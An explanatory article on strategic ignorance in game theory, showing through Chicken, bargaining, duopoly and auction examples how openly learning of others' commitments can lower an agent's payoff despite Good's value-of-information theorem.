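# Strategic ignorance: how learning about others' commitments can leave an agent worse off

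## What is the claim that knowing more can make an agent worse off?

Strategic ignorance means staying uninformed, and letting others know it, in order to change what they do. The idea comes from game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose. It rests on a claim that sounds wrong at first hearing: an agent can end up worse off for having found something out, even when the information is true, free and relevant to the choice in front of it. ("Agent" covers anything that chooses, whether a person, a firm, a state or a computer program.)

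The game of Chicken shows how this could happen. Two drivers, Row and Column, head towards each other on a narrow road, and each can swerve or go straight. Each cell in the table below lists Row's payoff first and Column's second.

| | Column swerves | Column goes straight |
|---|---|---|
| Row swerves | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| Row goes straight | 4, 1 | 0, 0 |

A best response is the choice that gives a player the highest payoff, given what the others do. The best response to a driver who swerves is to go straight, which yields 4 instead of 3. The best response to a driver who goes straight is to swerve, which yields 1 instead of 0. An equilibrium is a set of strategies in which each is a best response to the others. Chicken has two equilibria in which neither driver randomises. In the first, Row goes straight and Column swerves, and in the second they do the reverse. In a third equilibrium, each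 driver tosses a fair coin, and they average 2 each and crash one time in four. Row prefers the first equilibrium and Column prefers the second, and the payoffs in the table don't determine which one they will play.

A commitment can settle who swerves. A commitment here is a binding restriction that an agent places on its own later choices so that others will respond to it. Suppose Row pulls off the steering wheel and throws it out of the window in plain view. Column now gets 1 by swerving and 0 by driving straight, so Column swerves and Row gets 4.

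Row's move contains a threat, which is a commitment to do something harmful to both sides unless the other complies. If Column refuses to swerve, Row must now crash. Row then gets 1 point less than by swerving at the last moment, and Column loses the 4 points it would have got from a clear road. While the wheel was still on, Column had no reason to fear this, because a driver who can still avoid a crash does better by swerving.

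So, surprisingly, Row gained by having fewer options. But this worked only because Column could see this and would respond sensibly.

### The argument in four steps

The general argument takes Column's predicament and removes the cars.

1. The agent best-responds to whatever it learns about the others.
2. The others can foresee this.
3. So they commit first, choosing the commitment to which the agent's best response suits them most.
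4. So the agent would rather commit before it learns what they have done.

Step one looks like common sense, and most textbook accounts of rational choice assume it. Step two requires little cleverness from Row, who only has to know that Column will notice the missing wheel and adjust. Step three requires more, because Row must be able to make a restriction binding and to show it. In step four, Column goes through the same reasoning slightly earlier and moves to remove its own steering wheel. If both drivers do this at once, without having seen each other, they crash and get nothing, so step four gives each agent a reason to hurry even though hurrying isn't a good policy for the pair.

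Once Row's wheel is in the ditch, Column is better off knowing about it, since a Column who knows gets 1 and one who drives straight on in ignorance gets 0. The harm came earlier, when Row predicted that Column would know. The claim is therefore that an agent can be worse off for being the sort that finds out and adjusts, when others can tell that it is.

The best-known statement of the argument is *The "Commitment Races" problem* (Kokotajlo, 2019), a post on the AI Alignment Forum, a website for research on making advanced AI safe. The post describes agents that want to make commitments as soon as possible because whoever commits later has to adapt. Kokotajlo presented the claims as strong, vaguely stated and weakly held, and added in a later edit that people had been thinking about the problem since at least 2009.

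The claim is about "consequentialists" in an unusually strict sense, for whom *narrow consequentialist* is a safer name. *The Commitment Races problem* uses the word for agents that choose entirely by the expected consequences of their actions and give no weight to history. If someone has maliciously left such an agent with only bad and worse options, it picks bad, because the malice is in the past. The post deliberately excludes looser definitions that let "obeying the moral law" count as a consequence, since they would make everyone a consequentialist. A narrow consequentialist need not be selfish. An agent that cares only about curing disease can be one, and it will hand over part of its research budget to an extortionist if refusing would mean fewer cures.

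Kokotajlo describes such agents as both bullies and cowards. They threaten anyone who might give in and won't retaliate, and they give in to whatever incentives others set up, however those incentives came about. They do both because they weigh expected consequences. A threat that will probably work has good expected consequences for the agent making it, and once a credible threat is in place, giving in has better expected consequences for the victim than refusing. When two such agents interact, whichever commits first can influence what the other does, whether they are playing Chicken, dividing a pie, or choosing which equilibrium to play.

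Reputation can limit the first mover's advantage. A child who hands over lunch money today can expect the bully back tomorrow, so even a purely forward-looking child may refuse. Kokotajlo grants that this covers most ordinary cases, but replies that sometimes the stakes are too high or the reputational effects too weak. Kokotajlo also appeals to the folk theorem, a family of results about repeated games showing that, when players care enough about the future, a very wide range of outcomes can be equilibria, including lopsided ones. The theorem implies that repetition doesn't guarantee the first mover's advantage will go away, but it doesn't show how often lopsided outcomes will occur.

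Two anecdotes in the post show how far people are from the model. During a board game, a friend told Kokotajlo, roughly, that he was committing to make Kokotajlo lose if he played a certain move. Kokotajlo did not comply, but a narrow consequentialist would have if they believed the friend. Another friend, as a toddler, used to threaten to hold her breath until her parents gave her candy, but she had no way to bind herself to the threat. Step one fails in the first case and step three fails in the second, so the argument applies most strongly to agents that reliably adjust to commitments and face others that can reliably bind themselves.

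Whether an agent moves first, in Kokotajlo's sense, depends on which commitments it already knew about when it chose, not on clock time. Each agent learns about the others along its own timeline. If Column works out on Monday what Row will do on Tuesday, and gives way in advance, then Row has in effect moved first.

### Why the claim is surprising: Good's theorem

All this conflicts with one of the most secure results in decision theory. In 1957 the philosopher A. J. Ayer asked why anyone should prefer a probability that rests on more evidence to one that rests on less. In his example, a racehorse called Eclipse has one probability of winning given only that the champion jockey will ride, and another given that fact and many others. Ayer was attacking the view that probability is a logical relation between evidence and hypothesis. On that view both figures are correct, and it is hard to say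 why a bettor should use the second.

In a 1967 note, the statistician I. J. Good proved that if an agent can make a free observation before it chooses, its expected utility from looking first is at least as great as from choosing straight away. (Expected utility is the average of how much the agent wants each possible outcome, weighted by probability.) The value of information is the expected payoff with a piece of information minus the expected payoff without it, so Good's theorem means that the value of free information is never negative for a lone decision-maker.

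Several others had the idea before Good. Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, traces it through an unpublished note by the Cambridge philosopher Frank Ramsey, which Brian Skyrms found in the archives in 1986; a 1931 paper by the Polish logician Janina Hosiasson; and an independent proof in Leonard Savage's *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954).

The proof is short. Let the possible results of the observation be e₁, e₂ and so on, with probabilities P(e). Let V(a, e) be the expected utility of act a once the agent knows that the result is e. Then:

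- Choosing without looking is worth max over a of [ Σ P(e) · V(a, e) ].
- Looking and then choosing is worth Σ P(e) · [ max over a of V(a, e) ].

In both lines the sum runs over the possible results. The first line averages each act's value over all the results and then picks the act with the highest average, a*. The second picks the best act for each result and then averages their values. For any particular result, the best act is at least as good as a*, because a* is one of the available acts. Since this is true for every result, the second line is at least as large as the first, and the two are equal only when a single act is best for every result.

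Ahmed and Salow's *Don't Look Now* explains the theorem with the example of a bettor who can stake a dollar on a horse called Red Rum, gaining a dollar if it wins and losing one if it doesn't. The bettor can hear a free tip beforehand. Suppose the tipster forecasts a win half the time, and that Red Rum wins 70% of the time after a forecast of a win and 20% of the time after a forecast of a loss.

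| Plan | If the forecast is a win | If the forecast is a loss | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bet regardless | +$0.40 | −$0.60 | −$0.10 |
| Don't bet | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| Listen, then choose | +$0.40 | $0 | +$0.20 |

Without the tip, the bettor does best by not betting, which earns nothing. With the tip, the bettor expects to gain 20 cents, so the information is worth 20 cents. The bettor can still end up worse off for listening, because three times in ten the horse loses after a forecast of a win. The theorem is about the expected payoff before the tip arrives.

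Savage thought the result almost obvious because a person can always ignore what they have observed, so observing adds options without removing any.

### What the theorem assumes

As a statement about every situation, though, the theorem's conclusion is "clearly false", in the words of the philosopher Schwarz, in *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem*. The algebra is sound, so the trouble has to lie in what goes into it. Four assumptions do the work:

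- The agent maximises expected utility, with a single probability for each event.
- It is certain that it will update by conditionalisation, which means that on learning e it replaces its probability for each hypothesis with its earlier probability for that hypothesis given e.
- Looking costs nothing in money, time or missed opportunities.
- Looking does not change the facts on which the success of its acts depends. (It changes the agent's beliefs about those facts, which is the point of looking.)

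The assumption that information is free is the easiest to relax. If the tipster charges 25 cents for a tip worth 20, the bettor should decline. Defenders of Good's theorem like to handle every apparent exception by arguing that the information wasn't really free. Wheeler's *Less Is More for Bayesians, Too* describes this move as part of the lore of Bayesian decision theory, in which agents hold probabilities and update them on evidence, and argues that it doesn't cover every case. It doesn't explain much about Chicken. One can call the points Column loses to Row a "cost of looking", but nobody charged Column for looking, and the label doesn't explain why Column loses them.

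Some people have preferences that expected utility theory forbids. The classic example, from the economist Maurice Allais, uses a draw from 100 numbered tickets. Offered a 10% chance of $5 million or an 11% chance of $1 million, most people take the first. Offered $1 million for certain, or a gamble with a 10% chance of $5 million, an 89% chance of $1 million and a 1% chance of nothing, most take the certain million. Suppose they can find out, before choosing, whether the winning ticket is among the first eleven. Ahmed and Salow set up the tickets so that, if it is, both problems reduce to the same choice between a sure $1 million and a ten in eleven chance of $5 million. If it isn't, the options within each problem pay the same. Someone who makes that reduced choice consistently will, in one of the two problems, be willing to take the option they now reject. In that problem, judged by their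 current preferences, finding out can only hurt. Ahmed and Salow say only that it is far from obvious that such preferences are irrational.

An agent may also have a range of probabilities for an event instead of a single one. Wheeler would pay up to 10 euros for a ticket that pays 100 if Germany wins the next football World Cup, and would sell one for no less than 90, which amounts to a probability between 0.1 and 0.9. A second ticket pays 100 euros if a fair coin lands heads and Germany wins, or if it lands tails and Germany doesn't. Before the toss this ticket is worth 50 euros, because it has an even chance of paying whether or not Germany wins. Once the result of the toss is known, the ticket is worth between 10 and 90 euros, whichever way the coin landed. Decision theorists call this widening of the range dilation. A cautious buyer who judges each option by its worst expected value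 would pay 40 euros for the ticket beforehand but not afterwards. That buyer has a reason to pay someone not to reveal the result.

Agents may not be sure that they will meet the updating assumption. Neth shows in *Rational Aversion to Information* that agents who are uncertain whether they will update by conditionalisation can be rationally required to turn down free and relevant information. The Red Rum figures roughly illustrate why. Suppose a bettor suspects that any tip, favourable or not, will excite them into betting. If it does, listening is worth minus 10 cents instead of plus 20. If the bettor thinks this is more than two-thirds likely, it is better to leave the room than to listen.

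Even perfect updating may not be enough, because Good's proof also assumes that an observation gives exactly one of several mutually exclusive results. Ahmed and Salow describe an unmarked clock whose single hand can point in 60 directions. A glance locates the hand only to within one position on either side. Two bets are available, one that the position is odd and one that it is even, and each costs 60 cents and pays a dollar if it wins. Someone who hasn't looked gives each bet a 50% chance of winning and buys neither. Someone who glances when the hand is at 53 can rule out everything except 52, 53 and 54. Two of those three are even, so the even bet now seems worth 67 cents, but it loses. At every position the glance makes the losing bet look worth buying, so someone who looks is certain to lose 60 cents. The example depends on a disputed view in epistemology, that people can have evidence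 without being able to tell exactly what evidence they have. Anyone who rejects that view can keep the theorem.

These cases matter for the theory of individual decision-making, and Wheeler uses dilation to argue against the common view that information can do harm only in games. But each case requires the agent to be unorthodox or fallible in some way, with unusual preferences, imprecise probabilities, unreliable updating or inexact perception. The four-step argument requires none of these, and Column can lose to Row even while maximising expected utility flawlessly.

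### When the world reacts

Column's situation violates the fourth assumption, made in the framework of Savage's that Good used, that the state of the world is independent of what the agent does. Many puzzling cases in decision theory turn out to violate this assumption, a diagnosis for which Wheeler cites *Is Ignorance Bliss?* (2008), by Joseph Kadane, Mark Schervish and Teddy Seidenfeld. Violations are normal when there are other players, because a strategic player chooses partly by predicting how others will act, and what those others know affects how they will act.

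Suppose that in a game of Chicken the oncoming car has no driver, and a fair coin decides whether it swerves. Without looking at the coin, the human driver gets 2 on average from either swerving or going straight. A driver who looks can go straight when the other car is going to swerve, for 4, and swerve when it isn't, for 1. That averages 2.5, so looking adds half a point, consistent with Good's theorem. Now replace the coin with a second driver who can commit first and knows that the first driver will look. The second driver always goes straight, so the first driver swerves and gets 1. Good's proof doesn't apply here because it uses the same probabilities P(e) for the agent who looks and the agent who doesn't, and in this case the decision to look changes them.

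Knowing more can leave an agent worse off even when no one has made a commitment. In the economist George Akerlof's 1970 account of the used-car market, a dealer knows which cars are bad. Buyers know that the dealer knows, so they refuse to pay the price of a good car, and a dealer with a good car loses the sale. Warranties help by telling buyers what the dealer knows. Wheeler points out that the market would also recover if dealers became as ignorant as their customers.

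Wheeler works through an example from the game theorist Martin Osborne that isolates the effect more cleanly. Player 1 chooses top or bottom while Player 2 chooses left, middle or right, and the world is in one of two equally likely states. These are the payoffs in the first state, with Player 1's listed first and a convenient number in place of a quantity that Osborne leaves general. In the second state, the middle and right columns are swapped.

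| | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 1, 0.2 | 1, 0 | 1, 0.3 |
| Bottom | 2, 2 | 0, 0 | 0, 3 |

If neither player knows the state, Player 2 picks left, which gives her 2 against bottom and 0.2 against top. Middle and right are both gambles that average only 1.5 against bottom and 0.15 against top. Player 1 foresees this and picks bottom, so each player gets 2.

Suppose instead that Player 2 learns the state, and that Player 1 doesn't learn it but knows that Player 2 has. Whatever Player 1 does, right is better than left for Player 2 in the first state, and middle is better than left in the second. Player 1 can therefore be sure that Player 2 won't play left, so he plays top, which guarantees him 1. Player 2 gets 0.3.

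Learning the state hurts Player 2 in this game only when Player 1 expects it. In secret learning, Player 1 does not expect Player 2 to learn the state, so Player 1 still plays bottom and Player 2 gets 3, the best payoff in the game and 1 more than under ignorance. In open learning, Player 1 knows in advance that Player 2 will learn the state, and Player 2 gets 0.3, which is 1.7 less than under ignorance.

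Savage's freedom to ignore the observation does not protect Player 2, even though she could look and still play left. The teaching site Game Theory 101 explains that ignorance can make a cooperative strategy credible, and that private information can remove that credibility. Player 1 knows that Player 2 does better by abandoning left once she has looked, so Player 1 has no reason to believe her assurance that she will ignore what she saw unless she can bind herself to left before looking.

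## How does learning of a commitment hurt the player who learns it?

Whether Column loses by learning what Row will do depends on whether Row expects Column to learn it. In the equilibrium of Chicken where each driver swerves half the time, each expects a payoff of 2. Suppose Column has hidden a camera in Row's car and sees Row's choice once Row has made it. Row doesn't know about the camera and still swerves half the time, so Column's average payoff rises to 2.5.

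If Row knows about the camera, though, Row has no reason to randomise and goes straight every time.

| What Column sees | Row expects | Column expects |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 2 | 2 |
| Row's move, and Row doesn't know it | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Row's move, and Row knows it | 4 | 1 |

The camera is equally accurate in both cases. Column's overall loss from open learning, from 2 down to 1, combines a gain with a larger loss. If Row's behaviour stays fixed, seeing the move is worth 0.5 to Column, and Good's theorem guarantees that this part is never negative. Row's change of behaviour then costs Column 1.5. (Row gains a little even from the secret camera, because it prevents every crash.)

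Economists call secret learning "covert" and open learning "overt". In *Endogenous information acquisition in Bayesian games with strategic complementarities*, Amir and Lazzati (2016) consider secrecy a suitable assumption when nobody can verify how good a player's information is, the players cannot communicate, and little time passes between learning and acting.

Osborne's game showed the same pattern for information about the world rather than the other player's move. Liu's *Common Knowledge, Ambiguity, and the Value of Information in Games* analyses a close variant and traces the informed player's loss to common knowledge, meaning that everyone knows a fact, knows that the others know it, and so on. Without common knowledge, one player's decision to learn no longer affects what the other does, and the information has a positive value again. But Liu also found that cautious players who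 hold a range of probabilities can prefer less information even when their opponent will never find out, because new information can widen that range, an effect called dilation.

### Dividing a pie of ten

Two players divide a pie of 10 units. Each demands a whole number of units at the same time as the other. If the demands add up to 10 or less, each player gets what it asked for. Otherwise neither gets anything.

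An even split is an equilibrium of this demand game. If one player demands 5, the other gets nothing by demanding 6 and only 4 by demanding 4. The same reasoning applies to any other division of the full 10, such as 9 and 1 or 3 and 7. It is also an equilibrium for both players to demand all 10 and get nothing, since neither could do better by changing only their own demand.

Now let the second player see the first player's demand before choosing, and let the first player know this. The first player demands 9. The second can ask for 1 and get it, or ask for more and get nothing, so it asks for 1. The demand game has turned into an ultimatum, and the second player is left with the smallest unit. If the pie were $10 and the players could divide it to the cent, that would be one cent. (People in laboratories often turn down such offers, but a player who always best-responds will not.)

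Secret learning has the opposite effect. Suppose the second player thinks the first is equally likely to demand 4, 5 or 6. Without looking, its best choice is the safe demand of 4. If it secretly looks, it can take 6, 5 or 4 respectively, for an average of 5. Looking therefore gains it 1 unit on average if the first player doesn't expect it. If the first player does expect it, the second player gets 1 unit instead of 4.

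The second player can't avoid this by promising to demand 5 whatever it sees, because after a demand of 9 it would have to give up 1 unit to keep its word. Game theorists rule out such bluffs by looking for a subgame-perfect equilibrium, in which each player's strategy is a best response from every point the game could reach, including points it never reaches.

How much the second player loses by openly looking depends on what they would have got otherwise. A player who would have got 5 loses 4, while one who would have got 1 loses nothing. Bertschinger, Wolpert and colleagues (2015), in *Value of information in noncooperative games*, describe this as a general difficulty. Many games have several equilibria both before and after a change in what the players know, and the choice of which two to compare is arbitrary. They therefore illustrate the harm with a game that has a single subgame-perfect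 equilibrium both before and after the change.

### Choosing how much to produce

Two firms sell the same product, and each decides how many units to make. The price is 12 minus their total output, and production costs nothing. A firm that makes q units while its rival makes r earns q × (12 − q − r), which is highest when q = (12 − r)/2. If the firms choose simultaneously, each output has to be a best response to the other, which happens only when both firms make 4 units. The price is then 4, and each firm earns 16.

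Suppose instead that one firm, the leader, chooses first while the other, the follower, watches. The leader knows that if it makes q units, the follower will make (12 − q)/2. The leader's profit is therefore q × (12 − q)/2, which is highest at q = 6. The follower then makes 3 units and the price falls to 3. The leader earns 18 and the follower earns 9.

The follower has lost 7 because the leader knew the follower would see its output. Promising to ignore that output wouldn't help because, as Bertschinger and colleagues put it, the follower cannot credibly ignore what it has seen. Once the leader has made 6 units, the follower earns 8 if it still makes 4 units, but 9 if it makes 3.

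The leader also has a credibility problem, because if the follower has settled on 3 units, the leader's best response is 4.5 units, which would earn it 20.25. A follower that suspected the leader of planning to cut its output later would have no reason to reduce its own when the leader announced 6, and the firms would again produce 4 units each. So the leader gains only if it can't reduce its output later.

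The follower gains nothing in this game by secretly observing the leader's move. A leader that doesn't expect to be watched makes 4 units, and the follower sees this and makes 4, as it would have done anyway. Secretly observing a move helps a player only if it couldn't already predict the move.

A smaller version of the game keeps its essential features. The leader chooses either 4 or 6 units, and the follower chooses either 4 or 3. Each cell lists the leader's profit first.

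| | Follower makes 4 | Follower makes 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Leader makes 4 | 16, 16 | 20, 15 |
| Leader makes 6 | 12, 8 | 18, 9 |

If the firms choose simultaneously, the leader earns more by making 4 than by making 6 whatever the follower does (16 rather than 12, or 20 rather than 18). The follower's best response to 4 is also 4, so each earns 16. If the follower sees the leader's output before choosing, the leader earns 16 by making 4 and 18 by making 6, so it makes 6. This is the better choice only because the follower will adjust to it. Bertschinger and colleagues study a table from the economist Kyle Bagwell with the same ranking of payoffs. As in the argument here, they first assume that the follower sees the leader's choice without error.

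Both firms would prefer the top right cell, worth 20 and 15, to the 18 and 9 they end up with. They can't reach it because a follower that sees the leader make 4 units will also make 4.

There are 78 distinct two-by-two games in which each player ranks the four outcomes without ties. The political scientist Steven Brams, in *The Paradox of Omniscience and the Theory of Moves*, identifies six in which foreseeing the other player's choice puts a player at a disadvantage, provided that the other player knows about this foresight. In two more, the player without foresight comes out ahead but doesn't get its best outcome, and both players miss an outcome that they would both prefer, as the two firms do. Eight out of 78 is a modest share, but some of these eight games may be much more common among the situations that people, firms and states actually get into than they are on the list.

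### When the player who looks gains

A small change to the two firms makes open learning profitable. Their products are now similar but not identical, and they choose prices instead of quantities. A firm that charges p while its rival charges r sells 4 − p + r units and earns p × (4 − p + r), so its best response is to charge (4 + r)/2. If the firms choose simultaneously, each charges 4, sells 4 units and earns 16.

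If the follower sees the leader's price p, the leader's profit is p × (12 − p)/2, the same formula as in the quantity game. The leader charges 6 and the follower charges 5. The leader then sells 3 units and earns 18, while the follower sells 5 units and earns 25.

The leader makes 18 in both games, but the follower makes 9 when the firms choose quantities and 25 when they choose prices. The difference comes from how the leader gets the reply it wants. In the quantity game, it gets the follower to produce less by producing more itself, which lowers the follower's profit. In the price game, it gets the follower to charge more by raising its own price, which sends customers to the follower. Chicken is like the quantity game, because Row can make Column swerve only by driving straight at it. Openly learning of a commitment hurts a player when the commitments that draw a reply favourable to the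 other side are also bad for the player who has to reply.

In other games, moving first is a handicap. In matching pennies, two players each show one side of a coin. The first player wins a penny from the second if the sides differ, and the second wins a penny from the first if they match. Each player picks a side at random to avoid being predictable, and breaks even on average. If the second player can see the first player's coin before choosing, the second player wins every time. This is true even if the first player knows its coin will be seen, because it loses the penny whether it commits to heads or to tails.

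Matching pennies is a zero-sum game, so whatever one player wins, the other loses. Lehrer and Rosenberg (2003), in *Information and Its Value in Zero-Sum Repeated Games*, point out that extra information can never lower a player's equilibrium payoff in such a game. With two players, that payoff is the most a player can guarantee against an opponent trying to minimize it. Extra information gives the player more strategies, and the player can still ignore the information, so the guaranteed payoff can't fall. It doesn't matter if the opponent finds out, because the opponent was already trying to minimize the player's payoff. The argument requires that the opponent's own information stays the same. Threats can't arise either, since a threat must harm both sides and nothing in a zero-sum game does.

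Dreef and Borm (2003), in *On the Role of Chance Moves and Information in Two-Person Games*, prove the corresponding result for information about a chance event. In their example, a fair coin decides which of two zero-sum games is played. If neither player knows how the coin landed, Player 1 expects 2.5. If only Player 1 knows, that rises to about 2.79. If only Player 2 knows, Player 1 expects about 1.86, and if both know, about 2.14. So knowing how the coin landed is worth 2/7 to Player 1, whether or not Player 2 also knows.

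### Conditions that make information safe

Most conflicts aren't zero-sum, and for these the guarantees need other conditions. Neyman (1991), in *The Positive Value of Information*, objects to comparing an equilibrium of the game with an informed player to an equilibrium of the game without one, because this changes both what the player knows and what the others believe the player knows. Neyman argues that both situations should be parts of a single larger game. If the other players in such a game can't tell whether the extra information has arrived, they act the same way in either case. The player who receives the information can still do whatever it would have done without it, so it can't be worse off in equilibrium.

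Amir and Lazzati set out conditions under which secret learning is safe, as the hidden camera suggested. The game is finite, and the players have probabilities for whatever they don't know. Only one player's information improves, by drawing finer distinctions among the possible states of the world, and the player's rivals are unaware of the improvement. The theorem therefore doesn't help Column once Row has found the camera. One could follow Neyman and decline to call Column's loss a negative value of information, but Column would still get 1.

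Amir and Lazzati prove a related result for games in which each player wants to raise its own action when the others raise theirs, as firms do with prices in the example above. In such a game, a player who secretly acquires a better signal never does worse for it, before counting the signal's cost. Their proof also requires conditions on the signals, such as that higher signals go with higher states of the world and that a better signal tracks the state more closely. They don't analyze the case where the other players know about the better signal, and they knew of no general treatment of it.

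Open learning is safe for everyone if the players agree about what would be best. For example, suppose two friends want to meet at a café, but only one of two cafés is open. If both know which one it is, they can both go there, and neither could do better. Bassan, Gossner and colleagues (1999) prove a theorem based on this idea in *A Class of Games with Positive Value of Information*. Suppose that, with the better information, one combination of payoffs is at least as good for every player as any other they could reach. Then no equilibrium with less detailed information gives any player more than that combination does. The later version of the paper, *Positive value of information in games*, adds that the combination is itself an equilibrium payoff.

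The later version also proves that the condition is necessary in a particular sense. For any set of possible payoffs (technically, a convex polyhedron) in which no single point is best for everyone, there is a game with those payoffs in which some player strictly prefers an equilibrium with less information to every equilibrium with more. Chicken's payoffs form such a set, since Row's favourite outcome is 4, 1 and Column's is 1, 4. The result doesn't imply that information hurts a player in every conflict of interest. In the price game, the follower gains by looking even though the two firms are rivals.

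Anyone who can hurt a player by openly informing her has some power over her. *On the value of information in a strategic conflict* (Kamien, Tauman and Zamir, 1990) studies an outsider, the "maven", who has information that the players could use but takes no part in the game. The paper defines the inducible set as the outcomes that the maven can turn into the only equilibrium by choosing what to pass on, and uses it to calculate what the information is worth to the maven. In Osborne's game, a maven could profit from keeping quiet, since Player 2 would pay up to 1.7 not to learn the state openly, and Player 1 would pay up to 1 to keep her from learning it.

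When every player receives the same information, whether it helps or hurts them can depend on technical details of the game. In *The Value of Public Information in Common-Value Tullock Contests*, Einy, Moreno and Shitovitz (2015) study contests in which players improve their chances of winning a prize by spending effort, and the prize is worth the same to all of them. They describe extra information as increasing flexibility and reducing commitment. In their model the players are alike, and the cost of effort is a random amount multiplied by a fixed function of effort. The result depends on that function's curvature, a measure of how steeply the cost of each further bit of effort climbs. Public information never hurts the players if the curvature increases with effort, and never helps them if it decreases. The same economists had already found conditions of both kinds for two firms that choose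 quantities, in *The Value of Public Information in a Cournot Duopoly* (2002).

Learning about the market can have a different effect from learning about a rival's move. Basar and Ho (1974) analysed a model of two competing firms in which better information about an uncertain state of the world raises the average profit of the firm that has it and lowers its rival's.

### Small changes in what players know

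The comparisons so far have mostly been between knowing something and not knowing it. Bertschinger and colleagues ask what happens when a player's information changes only slightly. They treat its source as a noisy channel whose error rates form a list of numbers, θ. Let V(θ) be the player's expected payoff in a particular equilibrium, and let f(θ) be a measure of how much information the channel carries. For a small change δθ in the error rates, they define the value of information as the resulting change in V divided by the resulting change in f:

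⟨grad V, δθ⟩ / ⟨grad f, δθ⟩

Here grad V and grad f point in the directions in which V and f rise fastest. The theorem assumes that neither gradient is zero. Some small change will then raise f and lower V, unless the two gradients point in the same direction. If the channel has two or more error rates, the directions would match only by coincidence, so almost every game allows changes that give a player more information and a lower payoff.

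This is also true of a person making a decision alone, so it is less alarming than it sounds. Suppose two states of the world are equally likely. Investing gains 1 in the good state and loses 2 in the bad one, and not investing yields 0. A cautious adviser recommends investing in 70% of good states and 10% of bad ones. An excitable adviser recommends it in 92% of good states and 30% of bad ones. By the standard measure, the excitable adviser supplies slightly more information (0.32 bits against 0.30). But following the cautious adviser yields 0.25 on average and following the excitable one yields only 0.16, because the excitable adviser recommends investing in more of the bad states, where the loss is twice the gain in a good state.

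Good's theorem still holds, because hiring the excitable adviser instead of the cautious one swaps one set of errors for another without adding to what the investor already had. Bertschinger and colleagues make the same point about the statistician David Blackwell's theorem that adding noise to a signal can't help a lone decision-maker. Their result allows the errors to change in any way. If the only permitted change is to add or remove noise, the conflict with Blackwell's theorem disappears. They conclude that it is more useful to ask what share of the possible changes is harmful than whether any harmful ones exist. For the question of commitment, their result matters less than the simple comparison between a leader who expects to be observed and one who doesn't.

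They also give a condition under which more information can hurt every player at once. If some small change in the error rates would lower every player's payoff, then some change does so while also increasing information, unless grad f is a weighted sum of the players' own gradients with no negative weights. No change can lower every payoff in games where the payoffs always add up to the same total, since one player's loss is another's gain. Where such a change is possible and the channel has more error rates than the game has players, changes that increase information and hurt everyone should be common.

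A traffic example shows how everyone can lose. Every morning, 4,000 commuters drive to work through either A or B. Each route has a narrow road, which takes one minute for every hundred cars on it, and a wide road, which always takes 45 minutes. The commuters split evenly, and each trip takes 65 minutes. A 4-minute shortcut from A to B would let a driver use both narrow roads, but it is open only one day in ten. If nobody knows whether it is open, nobody tries it, because trying it would raise a driver's average trip to about 66.5 minutes. If everybody knows, they all take it on the days it is open, which puts 4,000 cars on each narrow road and lengthens the trip to 84 minutes. The average over all days rises to 66.9 minutes, so every commuter would be better off if none of them had been told.

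Nobody in this example commits to anything or exploits anyone. It also makes little difference whether the others know that one particular driver is informed. A single driver who discovered that the shortcut was open would get to work in about 44 minutes, and the other 3,999 would have no reason to change their plans. *Relevant Decision Problems and Value of Information* (Yang, 2018) makes the general point that secret and open learning are equivalent in models with a continuum of players, where no individual is large enough to affect what the rest do. Column, by contrast, is harmed only because the opponent cares what Column in particular knows.

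### Better informed and worse paid

A player can know more than its opponent and still earn less, but that is different from being made worse off by learning. *On Fundamental versus Strategic Uncertainty* (Awaya and Krishna, 2020) describes two players who each decide whether to invest. Investing pays θ if both invest and θ − 1 if only one does, and not investing pays 0. θ is equally likely to be −1, 0.75 or 2, though the middle value can be any number from ½ to 1.

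Player 1 knows θ exactly. Player 2 gets only a signal, which is always bad when θ is −1, always good when θ is 2, and equally likely to be good or bad when θ is 0.75.

1. Player 1 stays out when θ is −1 and invests when it is 2, whatever Player 2 does.
2. Player 2 invests after a good signal and stays out after a bad one. After a good signal, investing pays on average even if Player 1 would stay out at 0.75, and after a bad one it loses on average even if Player 1 would invest there.
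3. When θ is 0.75, Player 1 therefore expects Player 2 to invest half the time. Investing gives Player 1 an average of 0.25, which beats staying out, so Player 1 invests.

The players do equally well when θ is −1 or 2. When θ is 0.75, Player 1 gets 0.25 on average and Player 2 gets 0.375, because Player 1 sometimes invests alone and Player 2 never does. Player 1 knows θ exactly but can't tell which signal Player 2 received. Player 2 knows much less about θ, but after a good signal it can be sure that Player 1 will invest.

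Awaya and Krishna prove a version of this for normally distributed θ. The chance of a good signal rises with θ and passes one half at some value of θ between ½ and 1. If the distribution of θ is wide enough and the chance rises steeply enough around that value, there is only one equilibrium, and Player 2 earns more in it. If that value is below ½ instead, and the rise is steep enough, Player 1 earns more.

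They stress that this compares two players and doesn't measure what information is worth to either of them. In the three-state example, Player 1 benefits from knowing θ but still does slightly worse than Player 2. If Player 1 didn't know θ, Player 2 would still follow its signal, and Player 1's best choice would be to invest every time, for an average of about 0.08. Knowing θ raises that average to 0.75, even though Player 2 knows that Player 1 has this information. Player 2 averages about 0.79.

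A bidder in an auction can be worse off for knowing more about the item. Xu and Cavallo, in *The Strange Role of Information Asymmetry in Auctions*, analyse sealed-bid auctions in which the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid. The item is worth a private amount to each bidder plus a common amount that is the same for all. They compare an auction in which nobody knows the common amount with one in which a single bidder knows it and the others are aware of that. The informed bidder can do no better than bid what the item is worth to it, but the uninformed bidders bid differently than they would if nobody knew the common amount. If there is only one uninformed bidder, and under mild assumptions about how the values vary, that bidder bids more cautiously when its private value is low and more aggressively when it is high. Xu and Cavallo found cases in which the informed bidder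 ends up worse off than if it had known no more than the rest, and others in which an uninformed bidder ends up better off.

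## Can a player gain by refusing to look?

A player who would lose by openly learning of a commitment can try to avoid learning of it. The economist Schelling (1960) pointed out in *The Strategy of Conflict* that a threat can't work until it reaches its target. A racketeer can't sell protection to a shopkeeper who is never at home, and a kidnapper can't collect a ransom without some way to reach the family. Schelling even suggested a law, perhaps impractical, that would confine a kidnap victim's friends and relatives as soon as the kidnapping happened. The law would be hard on the families, but kidnappers would have nobody to bargain with and so less reason to kidnap anyone.

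Being reachable can even create a new threat. In Shakespeare's *Measure for Measure*, Angelo plans to execute a prisoner and has no reason to torture him. Then the prisoner's sister arrives to plead for his life. Angelo wants her, and threatens to torture her brother unless she submits. He gains nothing from the torture itself, but now there is someone who would make a sacrifice to prevent it. As Schelling observes, the sister would have suffered less if she had never made herself known.

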